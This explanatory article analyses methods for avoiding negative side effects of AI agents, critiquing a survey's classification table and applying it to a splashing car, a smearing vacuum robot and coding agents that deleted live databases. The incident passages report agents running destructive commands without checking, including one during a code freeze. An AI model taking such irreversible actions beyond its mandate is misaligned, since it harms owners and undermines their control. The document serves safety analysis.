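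Suppose a robot dirties four squares of a 20-square rug, at a penalty of 5 each, or 20 in total. In the box-pushing experiment, the deduction was 0.4 per square for removing a rug and 0.2 per square for covering it with a protective sheet. Removing this rug would be worth 20 − 8 = 12, and covering it would be worth 20 − 4 = 16, so the person should try the sheet first.

Covering the rug also protects it whatever route the robot takes, whereas moving it works only as long as the robot keeps to its current route. Neither change alters that route if the robot's state doesn't include rugs.

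Saisubramanian and colleagues gave the person 24 possible changes in the box-pushing problem. After at most five sample trips, she could choose one that eliminated the damage, whether or not the robot could have avoided that damage on its own. Considering only three sufficiently different changes worked as well as considering all 24, and with 50 or 100 sample trips it reduced the number of changes she had to test from six to three.

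An agent that learned from feedback failed on the same problem, but the researchers had allowed it no slack to take a longer route, and its state didn't include the surface.

The sample trips show the person where the robot goes, but she has to know what it can damage there. A few trips may also miss places that the robot reaches only by accident. In this experiment, it had a 10% chance of sliding to the right. If a vase is in danger only when the robot slides at one square, five trips would show no slide there 59% of the time.

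The method suits effects that the agent can't perceive or avoid, including those that depend on its history. Someone must be able and willing to change the agent's surroundings. An owner can cover a rug at home, but a car's passenger can't drain the puddles on a public road. Lasting changes may also interfere with other tasks or machines. For example, a barrier that keeps one robot off a rug may also block the vacuum cleaner.

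### Checking the survey's table

The 2020 version of the survey compared seven papers. The 2021 version added SafeLife, future tasks and environment shaping. The table below gives the 2020 entries for the original seven, with "any" where the survey lists a method as indifferent to a property:

| Method | Reversibility | Avoidability | Frequency | Stochasticity | Observability | Can the effect stop the task? |
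|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Irreversible | Any | Frequent | Deterministic | Any | Any |
| Asking about features (2018) | Irreversible | Avoidable | Any | Deterministic | Observable | No |
| Relative reachability | Any | Avoidable (2021: any) | Any | Any | Observable | No |
| Preferences from the initial state | Irreversible | Avoidable (2021: any) | Frequent | Deterministic | Observable | No |
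| Proving that no safe policy exists (2020) | Irreversible | Any | Any | Deterministic | Observable | Any |
| Attainable utility | Irreversible | Avoidable | Frequent | Deterministic | Any | No |
| Learned penalty with slack | Irreversible | Any | Frequent | Deterministic | Any | No |

The survey's table lists severity as "any" for every method except the learned penalty, which is for effects that are not safety-critical. A note under the table says that the methods generally target effects less severe than that. The note conflicts with the text of both the survey and the technical article, which present inverse reward design as suited to safety-critical effects.

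The entry "frequent" for inverse reward design is also doubtful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the lava in their experiment as a "rare but catastrophic terrain", and their worst-case calculation doesn't use how often the lava occurs. "Frequent" makes more sense for preferences inferred from the initial state, because rare accidents leave little evidence in that state.

"Irreversible" often seems to describe the test problems rather than a requirement of the method. Attainable utility penalized the closed door even though the robot could open it again. The 2018 querying method forbids even temporary changes to a locked feature. Only relative reachability without discounting requires damage to be irreversible before penalizing it.

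Attainable utility should probably be listed as "observable", like relative reachability, because according to the survey's own text both need a state representation good enough to calculate the change. Turner and colleagues only speculate that a few relevant auxiliary functions would work when the agent can't observe everything. In the learned-penalty row, "any" is correct for the damage but not for its trigger, since the agents failed when the researchers removed the trigger from their state.

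The technical article describes relative reachability as the only earlier method that distinguishes small effects from large ones, but attainable utility also does. Its penalty for the broken vase was ten times its penalty for the closed door, and Krakovna and colleagues describe it as sensitive to magnitude.

### Can these methods handle unavoidable effects?

Both changes between the versions concern avoidability. In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues listed relative reachability and Shah's method as suited to avoidable effects, and in 2021 as indifferent to avoidability. In their May 2022 technical article, the same three authors returned to the earlier view, stating that all the existing approaches they list target avoidable effects. That list includes relative reachability but not Shah's method.

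The experiments support the 2021 entry for relative reachability. When the box blocked the way, the agent had to make a change it couldn't fully reverse, and it chose the less harmful change. The off-switch test of attainable utility also involved an unavoidable effect, because the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. With the full method, the agent left the switch alone and didn't finish the task, which Turner and colleagues counted as the best outcome.

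The 2022 statement may reflect a stricter standard. With a weighted penalty, an agent facing unavoidable harm may choose the lesser harm, give up the task or accept the damage, depending on the weight. The penalty doesn't limit how much task performance the agent sacrifices. The slack does, and Saisubramanian and colleagues criticise the earlier methods for lacking such a limit. A table that distinguished "can reduce unavoidable harm" from "guarantees a level of task performance while doing so" would remove the apparent contradiction.

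### What "indifferent" leaves out

No method in either version of the table is specifically for reversible, rare, probabilistic, unobserved or safety-critical effects. For such an effect, a reader has to rely on the entries marked as indifferent, not all of which were tested. The learned penalty is indifferent to whether the agent perceives the damage, and the experiments tested this, since the agent received only the penalty. Relative reachability is indifferent to stochasticity because its formula contains an expected value, but Krakovna and colleagues didn't test this, since their experiments estimated reachability in a way that assumes a deterministic environment.

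The properties also omit some of the most important assumptions. One is whether the cause of the damage was present in training, which determines whether inverse reward design can help. Another is whether other people or processes change the surroundings, which determines whether the starting state is a safe baseline. A third is whether the harm comes from one action or a history of actions.

### Methods published since the survey

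*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) counts a side effect as harmful when it reduces what other agents can do. It uses the same kind of planning model as the formal test of reversibility, and turns this harm into costs that an ordinary planner can minimise. One example is the truck that cleans up oil so that a beaver and a raccoon can pass.

The method suits reversible effects better than a penalty that treats all damage as permanent, because the planner can weigh the effort of cleaning up the oil against the harm of leaving it. The planner can also choose the lesser harm when some harm is unavoidable. However, the model must include the damage and what the other agents want to do. If it leaves out the raccoon, the planner will treat blocking the raccoon's path as harmless.

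*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the difficulty of choosing λ. It extends attainable utility preservation from reward functions to arbitrary scoring functions, and uses conformal methods to adjust λ while the agent is in use. These statistical methods set a threshold from past errors. A common rule with a target error rate of 5% raises the threshold by 0.95 units after each error and lowers it by 0.05 after each success. One error then offsets 19 successes, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target.

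The paper's guarantee concerns the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so the method suits effects that are frequent enough to measure, including probabilistic ones. Calibrating it requires someone to detect the bad outcomes, although the agent need not perceive them. The method is less suitable for safety-critical effects, because an acceptable average rate can still include a disaster.

Several other recent methods also extend the range of effects:

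| Method | Effects it adds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state controllers (Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) | Effects that depend on the agent's history | Labelled trips and a list of relevant facts |
| Epistemic side effects (Klassen and colleagues, 2023) | Changes to what people know or believe | A model of how people will act |
| Blame assignment (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) | Harm from several agents acting together | A penalty for their joint state |
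| *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) | History-dependent effects with an unknown cause | Thousands of labelled runs, and harm that later actions can't undo |

None of these four methods was designed for rare effects, and a method that learns from labelled runs needs the harm to occur often enough to appear in them. Inverse reward design suits rare, safety-critical effects better because it can respond to a hazard before the first accident, but only if the hazard was absent from training and the agent's sensors can distinguish it from something familiar.

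## Choosing a method: three effects classified from start to finish

Several methods can suit the same classification. For an effect that is rare, avoidable and reversible, a designer could choose a detour, a more cautious agent or a clean-up afterwards. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues doesn't rank these options or say in what order to consider the properties. The order below is inferred from what the methods require, and the last column shows how much support each step has in the survey.

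| Question | If yes | If no | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the effect safety-critical? | Suspend the system and redesign it | Keep the system in use | Survey |
| 2. Can the agent avoid it at a price the user accepts? | Aim to eliminate it | Aim to reduce it, and weigh the remaining harm against the task | Survey for the trade-off; the authors' technical article for the price |
| 3. Can someone undo it in time? | Let the agent act, then check and repair | Prevent it by asking for confirmation or blocking the action | Inference, close to a suggestion by Canonaco and colleagues |
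| 4. Can the agent observe what the effect depends on? | Teach it with feedback | Change the surroundings, add a sensor or restrict the agent | Survey for feedback and surroundings; inference for the rest |
| 5. Is it frequent enough to learn from? | Learn a penalty from experience | Write a rule, or use a method that is cautious about anything unfamiliar | Inference; the survey notes only that frequency can affect the choice |

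Severity, price and reversibility determine how much prevention an effect needs, while observability and frequency determine which methods can provide it. Severity comes first because it determines whether the system keeps running while its designers work on the problem. A designer who started with frequency might dismiss a rare effect before learning that it can kill someone.

We consider how much effort it takes to avoid a side effect before whether it can be reversed, because reversing it also takes effort and may fail. If a short detour keeps the rug clean, there is no need to work out how to wash it. We consider whether the agent can observe what triggers the effect before how often the effect occurs, because more data won't help an agent whose state leaves out the trigger.

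Stochasticity and exclusivity don't need separate questions. An agent needs more examples to learn about a probabilistic effect, so stochasticity matters when judging whether the effect is frequent enough to learn from. If an effect prevents the agent from completing its task, the agent's reward already penalizes that effect, so correcting the agent's model may be enough.

A later answer can also change an earlier one. Losing a file may seem moderately harmful until someone finds that the backup is missing, so severity is worth reconsidering after checking whether anyone can undo the effect.

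### A self-driving car splashes pedestrians

The splash is the survey's main example, but Saisubramanian and colleagues don't cite a real incident of it, and their public repository has no entry for it. The values below come from the survey's description and the simulated driving problem, except for reversibility and observability, which are inferences about real streets.

| Property | A few puddles on the route | Every road flooded |
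|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate: not bad enough to withdraw the car | Moderate for each splash, but with many more splashes |
| Reversibility | Clothes dry within hours, without the car's help | The same |
| Avoidability | Avoidable at a small price | Avoidable only by driving slowly all the way |
| Frequency | Occasional | Common wherever people are walking |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic at high speed | The same |
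| Observability | The car can detect puddles and people but probably not wet clothes | The same, though depth may be harder to judge |
| Exclusivity | Does not prevent completion | The same |

In the driving problem, each square costs 1 to cross fast and 2 to cross slowly. Slowing down for two puddles on a 20-square trip raises the total cost from 20 to 22, or 10%. If all 20 squares are flooded, avoiding every splash raises it to 40. Few passengers would accept a trip that takes twice as long, so the car can only reduce the harm.

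Suppose a passenger accepts a 15% increase in cost, which is enough to drive slowly through three squares, and people are standing near five of the 20 flooded squares. If the penalty is 10 near people and 5 elsewhere, driving fast all the way gives a total penalty of 5 × 10 + 15 × 5 = 125. Slowing down at three of the squares with people nearby reduces it to 95.

On an ordinary wet day, the questions lead to a learned penalty with slack. The car can stay in use, it can avoid the splash with little effect on its trip, and its state includes the puddles and the people. Drying off later doesn't help a pedestrian on her way to a job interview, so prevention is better than repair. Splashes are also common enough in a rainy city to learn from, provided the feedback comes from pedestrians as well as passengers.

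In a city where it rains twice a year, the car would get too little feedback, so a written rule to slow down for standing water near people would work better. During a flood, the operator could also set a low speed limit on the busiest streets, which would protect pedestrians even if the car can't detect them.

### A robot vacuum smears animal mess through a house

This effect is better documented. The repository at Oregon State University lists cases in US households in 2016 and 2019 and records that the robot finished its cleaning cycle. The survey's source is a 2016 *Guardian* article whose headline quotes the robot's maker as saying "we see this a lot".

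| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate: unpleasant and unhygienic, but hardly a reason to recall the product |
| Reversibility | A person can clean a hard floor but perhaps not a pale carpet |
| Avoidability | Avoidable if the owner accepts one uncleaned patch |
| Frequency | Rare for each cleaning cycle, common over all homes |
| Stochasticity | Close to deterministic once the robot drives over fresh mess |
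| Observability | Probably unobserved, since the robot carried on |
| Exclusivity | Does not prevent completion |

Whether the smear is avoidable depends on how someone words the task. If the task is to remove all dirt from the floor, going around the mess leaves it unfinished. The formal definition counts only policies that complete the task, so the smear is unavoidable if the robot can't remove the mess cleanly. But an owner would rather have one dirty patch than dirt spread through the house. The task is better described as cleaning the parts of the floor that the robot can clean without spreading anything.

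A person can undo the damage, but the longer the robot keeps going, the more work this takes. If the robot reaches the mess five minutes into a one-hour cycle, it may spread the mess for another 55 minutes. A sensor that detects the smear could save much of this work.

Feedback is of little use if the robot has no sensor that can recognise the dog's mess, because the owner's complaint would apply to driving forward over the floor, which the robot has to do all day. She has to change the surroundings instead, for example by keeping the dog out of the room or checking the floor before each cycle. If the robot has a camera that can recognise the mess, a rule to go around it is enough.

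Whether accidents are frequent enough to learn from depends on who is learning. Suppose one cycle in 1,000 meets a mess and each robot runs once a day. A single home then has an accident about every three years, so its robot can't learn much from experience. Ten thousand homes have about ten accidents a day, and the manufacturer could use owners' photographs to help train a detector. In a home with a new puppy, the rate might be one cycle in ten, and a temporary barrier would soon be worth the trouble.

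### A coding agent deletes a live database

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website when the agent deleted the database of his online course platform. Nolan (2026) covered the incident for *Fortune* in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. Grigorev describes it himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata.

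The deletion involved Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as databases and servers. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a *state file*. Grigorev describes the following steps:

1. He wanted to move the website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, although the agent advised him to keep them separate.
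2. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started building a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it was doing this, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
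4. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice the change.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish with its first method and would run `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev let it continue because removing Terraform's resources with Terraform seemed sensible.

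The command removed the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Severity | Between moderate and safety-critical: a day without the platform and, for some hours, the prospect of permanent loss |
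| Reversibility | Reversible, but only by AWS and only because it still had a copy |
| Avoidability | Avoidable: someone could have checked what the command would delete |
| Frequency | Unknown: incident reports don't count the similar commands that did no harm |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic once the command runs with the old state file |
| Observability | Observable: the agent had access to the file that listed the live platform |
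| Exclusivity | Unclear: the account leaves open whether the command also removed all the duplicates |

Nobody was in physical danger, but Grigorev responded as the survey recommends for a safety-critical effect. He stopped the agent from running any Terraform commands. It can still help him prepare a plan, but he reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. The review takes a few minutes, much less time than a day's outage.

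Whether anyone can undo such a deletion depends almost entirely on the backups:

- If the same command deletes the only backups, the loss is permanent.
- If the cloud provider has kept another copy, its staff can restore the data, but the owner can't count on this beforehand.
- If the owner keeps separate backups, the deletion is reversible apart from any data added since the last one.

Grigorev had never fully tested restoring the backups he thought he could rely on. He now keeps separate copies. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checks that it can read the data. For his current system, the classification "reversible" is therefore based on a test from the previous night.

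PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had the same problem with its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes how a single request from a coding agent deleted both the live database and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage.

In Grigorev's case, the state file already contained the relevant information, so the agent didn't need another sensor. The PocketOS agent may have failed in the same way. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed which systems the deletion would affect and hadn't checked. A language model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused it. But if the explanation is right, "observable" only means that the agent could have known about the effect, and a safeguard has to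 make sure that the available information is checked.

The questions lead to a fixed block here rather than a learned penalty. One owner sees too few of these accidents to train an agent, and nobody would want to collect more examples from live databases. Grigorev added a block by switching on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that an explicit command can still remove the protection, so it is reliable only if the agent lacks permission to run that command.

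Telling an agent not to change anything is a weaker safeguard than blocking it from making changes. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a "code and action freeze". The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was meant to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent was evidently still able to make them.

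### Where two raters could disagree

A flood changes how much an agent must give up to avoid a splash, a camera changes what a vacuum cleaner can observe, and a backup changes whether a deletion is permanent. The seven values therefore depend on the agent and the setting as well as the effect. Two raters who imagine different settings can disagree without either being wrong.

| Effect and property | One rater | Another rater | What would settle it |
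|---|---|---|---|
| Splash: reversibility | Reversible, because clothes dry | Irreversible, because she missed her interview | Naming the person affected and her deadline |
| Smear: avoidability | Avoidable by going around the mess | Unavoidable, because the robot has to clean the whole floor | Writing down the task |
| Deletion: severity | Moderate, because AWS restored the data | Safety-critical, because the owner withdrew the agent's permissions | Choosing between outcome and response |
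| Deletion: observability | Fully observable, because the agent had the file | Partly observable, because it may not have read the relevant lines | The agent's logs |

A rater's classification can also depend on which source they read. According to the AI-generated summary in *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data". A rater who read only this would probably class the deletion as irreversible, while one who read Grigorev's post would class it as reversible. The post still leaves a small doubt, because the last nightly backup was made at 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion. If AWS restored that copy, it should lack the day's new work, although Grigorev reports getting everything back.

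Outsiders will find observability especially hard to rate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out records such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. Without these records, a rater can't easily tell whether the agent lacked information or ignored it.

Like the survey, comparable schemes provide little evidence of how well raters agree. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types, such as physical, financial and psychological. In nine rounds of testing, its working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. The group's software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, but the paper's account of the tests doesn't give the scores.

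Even a high score would have been hard to generalize to other users, because the group revised its definitions each week to increase agreement and hadn't yet tested them on outsiders. Its rule that annotators mark each harm as actual or potential would still help with side effects. An annotator who had read Grigorev's post would mark the permanent loss of his data as potential and the day's outage as actual.

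In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) rated preventability, which is close to avoidability. They classed failures as trivially preventable, preventable with some difficulty, preventable with great difficulty, or unpreventable. They gave no rules for choosing between these degrees and acknowledged an "unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in the ratings. Preventability is also broader than avoidability, because developers might have been able to prevent a failure that the finished agent could not avoid.

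Anyone who measures agreement on the seven properties should correct for chance, as alpha does. Two raters who each label a random 90% of incidents "does not prevent completion" will still agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of all incidents. The raters should also receive the same written description of the agent, the task and the setting. Otherwise, the score will partly measure how differently they imagine the case.

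### What the public repository records

Saisubramanian and colleagues created their repository because most research on side effects uses toy problems. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* page presents it as a source of more realistic test cases and a way to find out which assumptions are valid. Anyone can report a case to the university, and the team reviews it before adding it.

The repository lists seven cases: the smeared mess, the sleeping woman's hair, the seagulls in Boston, the blocked advertisements, the chipped paint, cars that swerve to find the centre of their lane, and Amazon's Alexa ordering dollhouses in response to a request on television. Each entry gives the task, the type of product, the side effect, the place, the date, a source and the contributor's name. Most also record whether the system completed its task.

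Exclusivity is the only one of the seven properties with its own field, task completion. Four entries record that the task or the product's other functions were unaffected, and two record that the system couldn't finish the task. The entry on blocked advertisements omits this information. A reader has to infer the other six properties from a sentence or two of description, and can rarely tell what the agent could observe.

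The newest case dates from November 2020, and all seven came from two of the survey's authors. The collection is therefore useful for examples but not for estimating how common any kind of effect is. It also contains no case like Grigorev's. An entry for his case would need fields for who could undo the damage, how long the repair took and what information the agent had.

### What developers of agents do

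For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build software agents. Each developer ranked five risks to their product, then listed the causes, consequences and safeguards for a risk their team had tried to reduce. Developers elsewhere may do less to reduce such risks, since everyone interviewed worked at IBM and had already dealt with them.

The developers' rankings put severe consequences first, as the order of questions above does, but the developers mostly considered consequences for the product. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned whether people would use it, and 12 mentioned failures after release. In such a ranking, a splashed pedestrian matters only if her complaint leads to a fine, bad publicity or lost customers.

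They also considered more of the drawbacks of avoiding side effects than researchers who use slack do. Twelve described safeguards that made the agent perform worse, which is the kind of loss that slack measures. But 22 mentioned the engineering work needed to build and maintain the safeguards, which slack doesn't include. That work can determine whether a team adopts a method at all.

Developers tended to give low priority to risks that seemed easy to fix. This is reasonable if someone fixes them immediately, but a low priority can also mean that nobody ever does. Grigorev turned on deletion protection only after he had lost his database.

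Some developers tried to make actions reversible. One aimed to ensure that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but that developer and others told the interviewers that not every action can be. Other developers had their agents ask for confirmation before acting. One agent has to ask before it runs a function that deletes a policy.

The developers' concerns about observability were more about what people can see than about what the agent can see. Sixteen worried that nobody would be able to explain or trace an agent's actions, and 13 made the agent's behaviour more visible, for example by showing its steps or sources. Such records don't help the agent notice damage, but they would help an owner notice it before the deadline for undoing it.

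Ten developers struggled to assess risks, partly because they lacked realistic examples. This may partly explain why so many of their safeguards restrict the agent and so few teach it about harm. Fifteen developers limited the agent to fixed steps, responses or formats, and eight limited its tools or how it could use them. None of the strategies Lee and colleagues describe is a learned penalty for side effects or a measure of lost options.

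Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because one language model was checking another's work. One developer described this as "introducing another point of failure". A fixed block on deletions, like Grigorev's, doesn't have this weakness.
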